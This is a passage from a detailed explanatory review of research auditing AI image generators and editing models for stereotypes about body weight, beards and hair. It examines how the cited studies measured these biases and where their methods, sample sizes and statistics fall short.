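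Gender could also explain some of the pattern. Image models tend to draw women thinner than men, so if DALL-E 3 mostly drew women for "pure" and "charitable" and men for "greedy", the first two would look thinner even if the model did not link those traits to body size. Warren and colleagues did not analyse gender. According to the record for their published pictures, *Image Dataset for Decoding Fatphobia* (2024), the labels cover each figure's gender and race as well as weight, so another team could compare figures within each gender.

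A model might also draw good people as thin because it draws them as conventionally attractive. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 associates attractive faces with positive traits.

### Poverty, health and disgust

"Poor" and "wealthy" reversed the usual pattern. DALL-E 3 made 87 percent of the poor figures underweight and 80 percent of the wealthy ones normal weight. Warren and colleagues trace this to an old association of wealth with ample food and poverty with hunger. They point out that it no longer fits the United States, where fatness often goes with poverty because cheap fast food is widespread and healthy food can be hard to find.

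The reversal shows that the model used thinness to depict hardship as well as virtue. This doesn't contradict the results for character, because poverty is a circumstance, not a way of behaving. Nor is the reversal evidence that the model portrays fat people favorably, since none of the wealthy figures was fat.

DALL-E 3 made 54 percent of the "unhealthy" figures underweight and 14 percent fat. The "healthy" figures ranged from very thin to average, and 46 percent were underweight, including a woman whose ribs were clearly visible. None was fat, and chance alone would produce such a difference in the share of fat figures less than once in 10,000 tries. The averages for the two words differ by only 0.16, a gap that chance could easily produce, because the underweight and fat "unhealthy" figures largely cancelled out.

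"Disgusting" is the most surprising of the remaining null results, because disgust is a large part of weight stigma. The disgusting figures were slightly lighter than the clean ones, and none was fat. "Gross" produced two fat figures, but 45 percent of its figures were underweight. Warren and colleagues found no obvious explanation. DALL-E 3 may have conveyed disgust through dirt or a grimace rather than body size, which someone could check in the published pictures.

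### How firm are the DALL-E 3 results?

Warren and colleagues tested all 20 pairs and found statistically significant differences for 16 at the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 tests at that threshold, one false positive is likely even if the words have no effect. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. Thirteen of the 16 differences remain significant at this stricter threshold. Twelve of them go in the expected direction, and the thirteenth is the reversed result for "poor" and "wealthy". The three that are no longer significant are for the pairs beginning with "undignified", "undisciplined" and "ungodly".

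The tests were also one-tailed, which means each checked for a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would have been fairer, since two of the significant results went against the hypothesis. Using them would double each p-value but leave both counts, 16 and 13, unchanged.

A different check treats each pair of words as one observation. If good and bad words were equally likely to have the heavier figures, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4 percent of the time. The overall pattern is therefore probably real for words of this kind, but it may not hold for others. The list doesn't include "cruel" or "dishonest", or any of the warm stereotypes about fat people, such as "jolly" or "motherly".

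The more serious gap is that Warren and colleagues didn't include a neutral prompt, such as "photo of a person" with no trait, so their results can't show whether the negative words made DALL-E 3's figures heavier or the positive words made them lighter. If the model's default person had rated about 3.3, the positive words would have changed the figures little and "lazy" would have changed them a lot. If the default had been near 3.8, most of the words, positive and negative, would have made the figures thinner.

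The published numbers contain several errors, none of which changes the conclusions. The percentages for "gluttonous" add up to 91, with 1 percent overweight and 42 percent obese. Changing the 1 to 10 brings the total to 100 and matches the audit's overall share of overweight figures, so the table above uses 52 percent for the two categories combined. The average for "lazy" is 4.58 in one place and 4.85 in another, and "austere" appears as both 3.20 and 3.02. The published differences fit 4.58 and 3.20. The text also counts ten negative words with fat figures, while the data show eleven, and once gives the overall gap as 0.57, although the two averages differ by 0.54.

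### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1

The audit by Porikli and Porikli gives some idea of whether other models behave similarly. They grouped their prompts into favourable and unfavourable attributes (such as "smart" and "successful" versus "ignorant" and "poor"), actions (such as studying versus fighting) and roles (high-income jobs such as doctor and engineer versus lower-paid ones such as janitor and farmer). The table gives percentages of figures, with results for the favourable prompts before the slash.

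| Model and prompts | Overweight | Men | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, attributes | 7 / 29 | 37 / 90 | 13 / 23 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, actions | 1 / 22 | 53 / 87 | 2 / 11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, roles | 5 / 10 | 94 / 85 | 16 / 22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, emotions | 26 / 26 | 51 / 72 | 15 / 12 |
| Flux-1, attributes | 14 / 32 | 68 / 88 | 24 / 46 |
| Flux-1, actions | 0 / 20 | 53 / 68 | 3 / 17 |

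Both models produced many more overweight figures when prompts described unfavourable attributes or actions. These prompts also produced more men and more old people, whom a model may depict as heavier regardless of the character described.

Gender alone does not explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced more overweight figures in the unfavourable set than in the favourable one. If every overweight figure in the favourable set was a man, then 7 of every 37 men in that set were overweight, or 19 percent. If the attributes had no effect on weight, the same rate would apply to the unfavourable set, which was 90 percent men, and at most 17 percent of its figures would be overweight. The actual share was 29 percent.

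The same calculation for age gives 12 percent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 27 percent in Flux-1. The Flux-1 figure is close to the observed 32 percent, so age alone could account for most of that model's result. Gender and age together might explain more than either alone, for example if old men were rare in the favourable set and common in the other. Breaking weight down by both age and gender would show whether they do, but Porikli and Porikli did not do this.

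The results for actions are harder to attribute to gender or age. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender alone would raise the overweight share from 1 percent to about 2 percent, and age alone would raise it to about 6 percent, but the observed share was 22 percent. However, actions are only indirect evidence about character, and some actions suit certain builds.

The choice of attributes also inflates the gap. The favourable ones included "fit" and "attractive", but "fit" describes a body, so it is unsuitable for much the same reason as "gluttonous" in the other audit. A fairer comparison would leave out both words.

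The Flux-1 samples again look small, as the percentages fit 50 labelled pictures on each side for attributes and 40 for actions. At those sizes, the attribute result would be 7 overweight figures against 16, a difference chance would produce about once in 20 tries. The action result would be 0 against 8, which chance would produce about once in 200. Both estimates treat the pictures as independent, but pictures of the same topic tend to resemble one another, so the real evidence is weaker.

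Unfavourable attributes also produced more underweight figures. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of underweight figures rose from 1 to 12 percent, while the share of average bodies fell from 92 to 59 percent. In Flux-1, underweight figures rose from 20 to 40 percent and average bodies fell from 66 to 28 percent. In both models, favourable attributes were associated with average bodies, and unfavourable ones with both thin and fat bodies.

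That seems to conflict with the DALL-E 3 results, which showed more underweight people for favourable attributes than for unfavourable ones. The studies used different words and labels, which could explain the conflict. "Poor" was one of Porikli and Porikli's unfavourable attributes, and it had a strong thinning effect in DALL-E 3. Their labellers also had only three categories and may have reserved "underweight" for people who looked gaunt, whereas Warren's cut-off included some who were just slim.

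### Blame, behaviour and status

Both audits suggest that unpleasantness alone doesn't lead a model to draw fat people. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, negative emotions such as sadness, which is unpleasant but not a fault, produced no more overweight figures than positive ones, though they produced many more men. *The thinness of GenAI* found fewer positive expressions on larger bodies. The two findings are compatible, because a model can make the fat people it draws look glum without drawing more fat people when the prompt specifies a negative emotion.

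The DALL-E 3 results don't fit well with the idea that the models associate fatness with a lack of self-control. Only 3 percent of the figures for "undisciplined" and 1 percent of those for "weak-willed" were fat, though both words name that failing directly. "Lazy" and "gluttonous" suggest an obvious scene, such as someone sprawled on a couch or bent over a heaped plate, but it is hard to say what a photograph of a weak-willed person would contain. The model may have learned that fat people appear in certain stock scenes without learning any general belief about their willpower.

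To test whether the scene or the character trait leads a model to draw fat figures, an auditor could describe the scene and leave out the judgement. If "a person resting on a couch" produced as many fat figures as "a person who is lazy", the model's association between couches and fatness would explain most of the result. The pictures would be equally unflattering to fat people either way, but a developer would need to change different associations to improve them.

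The results for political labels give little support to a general link between fatness and disapproval, because Flux-1 drew religious people and Republicans as overweight more often than it did fascists. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made half of its terrorists overweight but none of its Democrats, even though the Democrats were older. Bulky clothing may have made the terrorists, who were all men and nearly all Middle Eastern in appearance, look overweight to the labellers. There were so few pictures per label that neither result is strong evidence of what the models associate with fatness.

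The results for social status are mixed. DALL-E 3 drew the poor as thin, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 made people in low-paid jobs overweight twice as often as people in well-paid ones, though the difference was only 5 percentage points. Gender doesn't explain this difference, because the low-paid group had fewer men, and age alone would raise the share only from 5 to about 7 percent. "Poor" probably evoked hunger, whereas "janitor" or "farmer" evoked an ordinary worker. Wealth wasn't consistently linked to one body type either. None of DALL-E 3's wealthy people was fat, but 12 percent of its greedy people were, and many of those were hoarding money.

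### Evidence from newer models

All three models in these audits date from 2022 to 2024, and tests of newer models provide little evidence on weight and character. *IMPLICIT-Bench* started from 63 recorded stereotypes about physical appearance, including height as well as weight. Only 14 of them (22 percent) met its test for a stereotyped default in Qwen-Image, an openly available model from 2025, compared with 39 percent of stereotypes of all kinds. In one example, Qwen-Image, Stable Diffusion 3, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 each drew a thin woman when asked for a woman trying on a dress. With only one published picture per model, the example can't show how often this happens.

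Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, used a method that would suit studies of body size well. Each prompt describes two people and gives one of them a trait, without saying which one. For example, a prompt might introduce a grandson and a grandfather and say that one is struggling with an app. The model either assigns the trait to someone or leaves the picture ambiguous. Physical appearance was one of seven categories, with ten prompts in English and ten in Korean.

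Park and colleagues pooled the categories, so their results don't show how the models depicted fat people in particular. Across GPT Image 1.5, GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, about 26 percent of the photographs followed the stereotype, 11 percent reversed it and the rest were neutral. Of the four-panel comics, 44 percent followed it and about 37 percent reversed it. Park and colleagues conclude that comics amplify stereotypes, but among the outputs that weren't neutral, the share that followed the stereotype fell from about 70 percent in photographs to 54 percent in comics. The comic format seems mainly to have made neutral outputs less common.

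One of the comics addressed weight directly in its narration, which read "a person eats vegetables regardless of one's shape". Park and colleagues regard this as a surface-level strategy, because a model can generate text that contradicts a stereotype alongside images that still show it.

The same method could measure whether a current model links laziness with fatness. An auditor would write a prompt describing a fat person and a thin person who share a flat, add that one of them never does the washing-up, and count how often each appears on the couch. Every picture would include both people, so the model's tendency to draw few fat people by default would not affect the count. The auditor would need to give both flatmates the same gender and age to avoid the confusion that hampers the older results.

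## Who is drawn with a beard?

Researchers have described beards in AI-generated pictures far more often than they have counted them. The best-known claim is that Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model from 2023, depicted nearly all Middle Eastern men as bearded, brown-skinned and in traditional attire. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki make this claim in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), and it also appears in the abstract of the version in *Scientific Reports* (2025).

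The evidence about beards is thinner than the abstract suggests. It comes from a random sample of pictures that the researchers themselves call "very small", in which every man had a beard and brown skin. In their detailed description of the sample, the women are the ones wearing traditional attire. On a much larger set of pictures, the researchers measured only how closely the faces resembled one another.

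### Measuring likeness

AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of six groups: Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and White people. A neural network trained to recognise faces turned each face into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar faces get similar lists. The researchers then compared every face with all the others in its group, using cosine similarity:

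cosine similarity of A and B = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂ + …) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose a group has three faces and each embedding has two numbers: A is (3, 4), B is (4, 3) and C is (5, 0). All three have length 5. The similarity between A and B is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, between A and C it is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60, and between B and C it is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80. The average similarity to the other two is 0.78 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.70 for C, so C is the most distinctive face. The group's mean similarity is about 0.79.

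The study compared each face with 999 others. Middle Eastern faces were the least varied, with the highest mean similarity, 0.61. Latino faces averaged 0.54, and White faces were the most varied.

These scores measure overall likeness, and no single number in an embedding represents a beard. Still, *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) reports that, in real photographs, face-recognition software rates a bearded man and a clean-shaven man as less alike than two bearded men. Giving every man a beard would therefore probably raise a group's score, but so would giving everyone the same age or expression. A group of bearded men who otherwise looked very different could score the same as a group of men with nearly identical faces, half of them clean-shaven.

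The mix of men and women matters too, because AlDahoul and colleagues averaged similarity scores over each group without separating the sexes. To take an invented example, if two faces of the same sex scored 0.65 on average and two of opposite sexes scored 0.45, a group with equal numbers of men and women would average 0.55, while a group that was 90 percent men would average 0.61. A model could therefore appear to draw one group as more alike simply by drawing fewer women.

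The study also gives no scores for real photographs of each group. Face-recognition networks can rate people from some groups as more alike than people from others, often because those groups were rare in the training photographs. Part of the gap between Middle Eastern and White faces may therefore come from the network. But the network can't account for the whole 0.61, because a version of the image model retrained to vary its faces scored 0.41 for the same group.

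Another result in the study supports the finding that the model drew groups as types. The researchers' race classifier correctly identified 78 percent of real photographs and 88 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures, and Middle Eastern people were among the groups that were easier to identify in the generated pictures. Faces that stay close to a type would produce this pattern, but so would sharp, front-facing portraits, which are easier to classify than everyday snapshots.

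### "Terrorist" prompts

Early research on image models found a link between beards and threat. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked an early version of Stable Diffusion for "a photo of the face of a terrorist", without mentioning origin, religion or facial hair. They describe the results as brown faces with dark hair and beards, and connect them with an American narrative that has served to justify hostile policies towards Middle Eastern men.

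Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 pictures and published ten, chosen at random. If all ten faces had beards, the true share would probably be above 74 percent, because a lower share would produce ten out of ten less than 5 percent of the time. But they did not count the beards, and their description could also fit eight out of ten.

Later audits used more pictures but recorded race instead of beards. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 "terrorist" pictures with Stable Diffusion XL. Their classifier labelled more of them Middle Eastern than any other race, and none White. Porikli and Porikli write that over 90 percent of the terrorists were Middle Eastern in both models they tested, but their tables list 98 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only 67 percent for Flux-1, with the other 33 percent White. The Flux-1 percentages could come from as few as six pictures, so they don't establish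 that the newer model had a milder stereotype.

Race counts can't replace beard counts, partly because a beard may influence the race label. AlDahoul and colleagues' results for 32 professions give some reason to suspect this. Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly women for six of the professions, including nurse and secretary, and the classifier labelled at most 3.1 percent of the people in each as Middle Eastern. In the other 26, where the model drew mostly men, the median share was about 12 percent, and the share reached 23 percent for doctors and 38 percent for garbage collectors.

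The model may have drawn more Middle Eastern men than Middle Eastern women. The classifier may also have labelled some dark-haired, bearded men as Middle Eastern because of their beards. In that case, the figures for "terrorist" would partly measure facial hair. Checking the race labels separately for bearded and clean-shaven men would help to tell these explanations apart.

AI models that describe pictures don't seem to associate beards with crime in general. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) estimated how strongly four vision-language models associate facial hair with various words. The table gives the estimates.

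| Model | "Criminal" | "Intelligent" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.29 | 0.52 |

All four models associated facial hair more with intelligence than with crime. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the difference may not be real for any one model. These models also evaluate faces rather than draw them, and "criminal" doesn't mean the same thing as "terrorist". Still, the estimates don't support the idea that AI models associate every beard with danger.

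### Stubble on attractive men

In *My Kind of Woman*, Doh and Karagianni (2024) counted facial hair in generated images. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model, for front-facing photographs of attractive and unattractive men and women, each specified as White, Black or Asian. They requested 200 pictures per combination and kept the 2,324 in which software found a face. A classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, then labelled the features.

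Doh and Karagianni published only the ten most common labels for each set. A label missing from the list must be rarer than the tenth, which gives the upper limits in the table. The labels overlap, so the columns don't add up to 100.

| Label | Attractive men (%) | Unattractive men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No beard | 46 | 55 |
| Five o'clock shadow (stubble) | 45 | 14 at most |
| Goatee | 30 | 38 |
| Moustache | 28 at most | 23 |

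The main difference was in stubble, which was at least three times as common on the attractive men. They were also somewhat more likely to have a beard of some kind, while goatees were more common on the unattractive men.

Age may explain part of the difference in facial hair. The unattractive men looked older, and nearly a third of the unattractive White men appeared to be in their fifties, compared with none of the attractive ones. The model may have linked stubble to youth and goatees to middle age, without separately linking facial hair to good looks. Comparing men of the same apparent age would test this.

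The classifier's results for women offer a rough check on its accuracy. It labelled 99 percent of the attractive women and 96 percent of the unattractive ones "no beard", so it seldom found beards where they would be unexpected. But it also labelled about 96 percent of the men in both sets as having big lips, compared with 34 percent of the attractive women, which is hard to believe. At least some of its labels were unreliable on these pictures, and nobody checked the beard labels by hand.

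Doh and Karagianni also observed that the model never drew Black people without a beard, presumably meaning Black men. They base this on composite faces, made by laying many pictures over one another. A composite can show that most of the men had beards, but it would hide a few clean-shaven faces.

The counts are compatible with the observation. If Black, White and Asian men each made up a third of the men and every Black man had a beard, then about 30 percent of the attractive White and Asian men had beards, and about 18 percent of the unattractive ones. Separate counts for the three groups would show whether the observation is correct, but the published figures are averages over all of them.

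How far such a gap departs from reality depends on which photographs are used as the baseline. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* reports that software found facial hair on 90 percent of African-American men and 70 percent of White men in MORPH, a collection of photographs widely used in face-recognition research. In the researchers' own collection, the figure for White men was 25 percent.

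Every prompt behind these figures specified whether the man was attractive, so the figures don't show what Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew by default. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 26,400 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model. The set includes pictures from prompts that didn't mention attractiveness, 200 for each combination of race and gender. These include 1,200 men across the two models, enough to measure how often each model adds a beard or stubble that the prompt didn't request.

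### Jobs, religion and authority

The evidence on beards and occupations is mostly anecdotal. Porikli and Porikli show four randomly generated Flux-1 pictures for "a person making pizza" and remark on the White men with beards and hats. For "a person making sushi", they saw mainly Asian women. If half of Flux-1's pizza makers had beards, about one in 16 sets of four pictures would still show only bearded men. Four pictures can suggest a stereotype worth testing, but they are too few to show how common it is.

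Professors may also be drawn with beards, since a grey beard is a familiar sign of learning in cartoons and films. In AlDahoul and colleagues' audit, 97 percent of the 10,000 professors generated by Stable Diffusion XL were men, but the researchers did not record facial hair. *GLEaN* (2026) blended more than 1,000 pictures into one portrait for each of 40 prompts, including "a professor", "a judge", "a pastor" and "a leader". Its statistics cover gender, skin tone, age and emotion. Like Doh and Karagianni's composites, a blended portrait might reveal a beard if it was very common, but it does not show what percentage of the pictures had one, and beards of different shapes would blur into a shadow on the jaw.

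None of the audits discussed here counted beards on Sikh, Jewish or Muslim men, or even provided sample pictures for religion. Porikli and Porikli mention depicting Muslims only with hijabs or beards as a possible bias, but their results on religion concern symbols and places of worship. When they asked for a religious person, 96 percent of the figures in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and all of those in Flux-1 were men, most of them old. Many may have had beards, but the published labels don't cover beards.

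A count of beards in generated images would need a different baseline for each religious group. Many observant Sikh men leave their hair and beards uncut as a religious duty, so a high share of beards in pictures of Sikh men could be accurate, and it would be more useful to check whether the beards and turbans varied. Among Jewish men, full beards are most common in strictly Orthodox communities, so a model that gave one to every "Jewish man" would be depicting a minority as the whole group. Beard-wearing among Muslim men differs widely between countries and generations, so a worldwide figure would be a poor baseline for pictures of, say, young men in Turkey.

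Auditors would also need to record the style of the beard. *SCALEX* (2025), a method for exploring what diffusion models have learned, uses a list of facial-hair descriptions ranging from patchy stubble and pencil-thin moustaches to long, unkempt beards. Sorting pictures into a few such types would show whether a model gave different groups different beards, for instance neat stubble for White men and long beards for Middle Eastern men.

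*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* used a classifier to score generated faces for stubble, goatees, moustaches, sideburns and the absence of a beard. The study used these scores only as control variables in its analysis of attractiveness and did not publish how common each feature was. Its 27 systems include GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, all released in 2026, so tabulating the existing scores would give a first estimate for models much newer than those counted above.

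The main set of prompts called for 40 pictures of Middle Eastern or North African men from each system, spread over eight occupations. If all 40 from one system showed beards, the system's true rate of bearded men for those prompts would probably be above 93 percent. Someone would first need to check the classifier's scores against human labels, because it was also trained on CelebA, where Wu and colleagues found many clean-shaven faces labelled as bearded.

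## How do models use hair length and hairstyle?

Many viewers take a beard as a sign that a figure is a man and long hair as a sign that it is a woman. Visible features like these are called gender-marking cues. They matter more in a generated picture than in life because an invented person has no name, voice or view of their own gender. A model asked for a woman can show that the figure is one only through its appearance.

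### Is long hair part of the request?

Chakraborty and colleagues measured hair length and facial hair but left them out of their bias score. They used four openly available models, released between 2022 and 2024, to generate 1,000 pairs of pictures per model. Each pair showed a man and a woman at work, generated from the same seed. The table shows how much the two pictures differed on three groups of features. Each number is the average difference between the woman's picture and the man's, divided by how much that difference varies from pair to pair.

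| Model | Pose, gaze, activity and objects | Expression, clothes and jewellery | Hair length, facial hair and make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.61 | 1.42 | 1.93 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 1.59 | 1.94 |

In all four models, the gender-marking cues separated men from women more sharply than anything else. If the differences follow a bell curve, a score of 1.9 means the woman had the more typically feminine cues in about 97 percent of pairs, and a score of 0.42 means her pose and activity were more typical of women than the man's in about 66 percent. The gender-marking scores combine hair with beards and make-up, so we can't tell from them how many of the women had long hair.

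The case for leaving these cues out of a bias score is that the user asked for them. Someone who types "a woman working as a firefighter" for a recruitment poster wants viewers to see a woman, so a correction that made her hard to recognise as a woman would defeat the purpose.

A user who asks for a woman hasn't asked for long hair, and many women have short hair. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) labelled the hair of 508 women in the parliaments of three African and three European countries. They classed 72 percent of the dark-skinned women and 46 percent of the light-skinned women as having short hair. Members of parliament aren't typical of all women, but a model that gave every woman long hair would misrepresent this group.

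Long hair isn't always necessary for recognising women either. Muthukumar and colleagues also trained gender classifiers on photographs with the hair cropped out, and one still recognised 98 percent of the light-skinned women and 82 percent of the dark-skinned women. But replacing long hair with other cues, such as lipstick, can substitute one stereotype for another. The researchers found that lips, cheeks and eyes, often with make-up, led another classifier to label faces "female".

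Much of the disagreement disappears if auditors separately measure the gap in hair length between men and women and the variety among women. The gap indicates whether viewers can see the requested gender. Suppose one model gives long hair to 60 percent of women and 10 percent of men, while another gives it to all women and no men. Hair length is a useful gender cue in both, but only the first model varies it among women. The scores in the table measure only the gap.

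### Counting women by their hair

Many audits use prompts that leave gender open, such as "a doctor", and then have people or software label each figure as a man or a woman. Porikli and Porikli report that their labellers judged figures to be men by their facial hair, shorter hair, broader shoulders and more angular faces, and women by their longer hair, lack of facial hair, narrower shoulders and softer faces.

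Labels like these make claims about hair circular. Suppose a model draws 100 surgeons. Most viewers would see 40 of them as women, and 20 of those 40 have short hair. A labeller who went by hair alone would report 80 men and 20 women. The audit would miss half the women and find that every woman had long hair, because the labeller counted only people with long hair as women. Real labellers weigh several signs, so the error would be smaller but in the same direction.

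Muthukumar and colleagues found errors of this kind in IBM's Watson, a commercial gender classifier, as it stood in August 2018. It recognised 75 percent of dark-skinned women with short hair as women, and 92 percent of those with long hair. For light-skinned women, the figures were 90 and 99.5 percent. The exact rates are doubtful because the study also reports that 29 of the 33 dark-skinned women misclassified as men had short hair, which implies accuracy of about 81 percent for short hair and 93 percent for long. Either way, the service was clearly less accurate for dark-skinned women with short hair than for those with long hair.

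The researchers nonetheless conclude that hair length doesn't explain why the service did worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned ones, since the gap persisted in classifiers given photographs with the hair cropped out. The service's published error rates support this conclusion. They imply that if short hair had been as common among the dark-skinned women as among the light-skinned women, accuracy for dark-skinned women would have risen from about 80 to 84 percent, still far below the 98.5 percent for light-skinned women. The service may still have used hair, though, because the cropped photographs went to different classifiers, and the original classifier had higher error rates for short-haired women of both skin tones.

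A classifier from 2018 is a poor guide to the vision-language models that now do much of the labelling. Chakraborty and colleagues provide a newer, indirect check, because their paired prompts specified each person's gender. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled all the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the requested gender. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 200 of the women and 200 of the men. It never chose the opposite gender, but it labelled 13 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men as unclear.

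Hair may be part of the reason Claude found the gender of more women than men unclear. When Chakraborty and colleagues used a sampling method that draws men and women more alike, the gap in hair, beards and make-up narrowed from 1.93 to 1.69, and the share of women whose gender Claude found unclear rose to 21 percent. The method also changed poses and activities, so the cause could be something other than hair. Either way, an auditor who discarded unclear figures would lose mostly women. If many of those women had short hair, or hair hidden under a helmet, the remaining women would look more alike than the full set the model drew.

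### An audit that avoids gender labels

Auditors can avoid this circularity by naming the gender in the prompt and counting visible features, without labelling anyone a man or a woman. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* because they believe nobody should infer a person's gender from appearance alone. They add that existing classifiers perform poorly on transgender people.

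They combined "a woman" or "a man" with 16 settings, such as "sitting at a table" or "riding a bike". In half the test, the prompt said nothing about clothes. In the other half, it also named one of 15 items, as in "a man in boots standing on a skateboard". CogView2, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, all from 2022, drew five pictures per prompt. Three people checked each picture for the items, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated:

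difference score = average over the 15 items of |share of "woman" pictures with the item − share of "man" pictures with the item|

A score of 0 means that every item was equally common for both. The table gives the results.

| Model | No item in the prompt | Item named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

CogView2 followed prompts less closely than the other two models, and its pictures contained fewer of the items no matter who was in them, so its low score in the first column is not evidence of fairness.

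In all three models, the gap between how often men and women were shown with an item was larger when the prompt named the item. This is partly because items appear more often when requested, which leaves room for a larger gap. But the models also had trouble with some requests for only one gender. None could reliably generate a man in a dress, and CogView2 and Stable Diffusion had trouble generating a woman in a tie. These failures are worse for users than a biased default because users can't correct them by being more specific.

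The 15 items were all clothes or accessories, such as boots, jeans, hats and gloves, so the audit contains no evidence about hair or beards. Researchers could easily adapt its design to hair, though. Prompts for "a woman" and "a man" would show the model's default hair lengths, and prompts for "a woman with a buzz cut" or "a man with waist-length hair" would show whether it can produce other lengths.

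Zhang and colleagues also show how to study prompts that don't specify gender. They compared 20 pictures of "a lawyer" with 20 of "a female lawyer" and 20 of "a male lawyer", counting suits, shirts, ties and glasses. The unspecified lawyers were closer to the men (a difference of 0.13) than to the women (0.35). An auditor could use the same method to check whether the unspecified lawyers' hair length is closer to the men's or the women's, without having to judge the gender of anyone pictured.

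### Asking for a new hairstyle

Image-editing models change an existing photograph according to a written instruction. An instruction to change one feature should leave the others alone, so unrequested changes, which researchers call overedits, offer another way to find out which features a model links.

Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six editing models from 2024 and 2025. They compiled 169 attributes of hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, and used them to create 140 instructions in sequences of four. They applied these to 1,066 celebrity photographs, which gave about a million images, counting the original in each sequence. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to record eight features of every image, including hair colour, hair type and beard. A change in a feature the instruction hadn't mentioned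 counted as an overedit.

The models made an average of about 25 overedits per 100 instructions. Flux-Dev, which its developers optimised for generating images rather than editing them, made 64 to 68, which raised the average considerably. The other five models made between 14 and 28.

Many of the most frequent overedits involved hair. When asked for a bob cut, three of the six models made the hair straight in at least 15 percent of the images, and three made it brown at least that often. Nair and colleagues infer that the models learned to associate bobs with straight hair. The pattern holds across hundreds of faces, but only two of the 140 instructions asked for a bob, and one of those followed a request for "pin-straight" hair in the same sequence.

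Some of the changes to brown may also be labelling errors. Gemini chose from a list of hair colours that included blue, green and pink but not blond or grey, so it might have labelled the same dark blond hair differently before and after an edit.

The next table gives the number of overedits per 100 instructions about hair or facial hair. The figures for women and men come from CelebA. The last two columns come from CelebSET, a smaller collection with skin tone labels, which the researchers used to compare light- and dark-skinned men and women. They tested SeedEdit only on CelebSET.

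| Model | Women | Men | Dark-skinned men | Next-highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 12.6 | 18.0 | 32.1 | 15.3 |
| Bagel-Edit | 14.4 | 23.5 | 38.7 | 23.2 |
| Flux Kontext-Pro | 14.7 | 25.5 | 38.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-Edit | 20.4 | 30.4 | 49.9 | 28.5 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | – | – | 33.3 | 17.0 |
| Flux-Dev | 51.6 | 85.0 | 106.7 | 76.9 |

Flux-Dev's figure for dark-skinned men exceeds 100 because one edit can change several features by mistake. Every model made more overedits on men than on women, and the most on dark-skinned men. On CelebA, the models also made 1.3 to 1.5 times as many hair overedits on older faces as on younger ones.

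Models can change more on men's faces because beards and moustaches are two of the eight features. This can't fully explain the pattern, because in four of the six models the next-highest group for overedits was women, ahead of light-skinned men. Nano Banana was also an exception to the pattern for hats and glasses, with 50 overedits per 100 instructions on dark-skinned women and 33 on dark-skinned men.

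The dark-skinned men in the study were 16 celebrities in 95 photographs, so a few unusual faces could have affected the averages. Gemini's labels matched those of human annotators for only 80 percent of features. If Gemini labelled some groups less consistently, for instance by alternating between "buzz cut" and no hairstyle for the same cropped hair, its errors would look like overedits. Comparing its accuracy across the groups would show how much of the gap is real.

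The results for facial hair were more encouraging. Nair and colleagues compared edits to photographs of men and women, using 17 instructions that usually apply to men, such as adding a pencil moustache or a bushy beard. They found no consistent advantage for men. Most of the models did about as well on women, though Nano Banana did slightly better and Flux-Dev did worse. Adding a beard to a photograph of a woman is easier than generating a bearded woman from nothing, because the woman is already in the picture.

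### Texture, grey hair and baldness

The editing study gives only a rough idea of what models do to Black people's hair. Its "curly" category combines coily, kinky and afro-textured hair with spiral curls, so turning an Afro into loose ringlets would not count as an overedit. The hairstyles it tested were buzz cuts, bobs and spiked hair, with no braids, locs or cornrows. Even so, requests for curly hair had some of the largest gaps between skin tones in all six models, and dark-skinned people always had more overedits.

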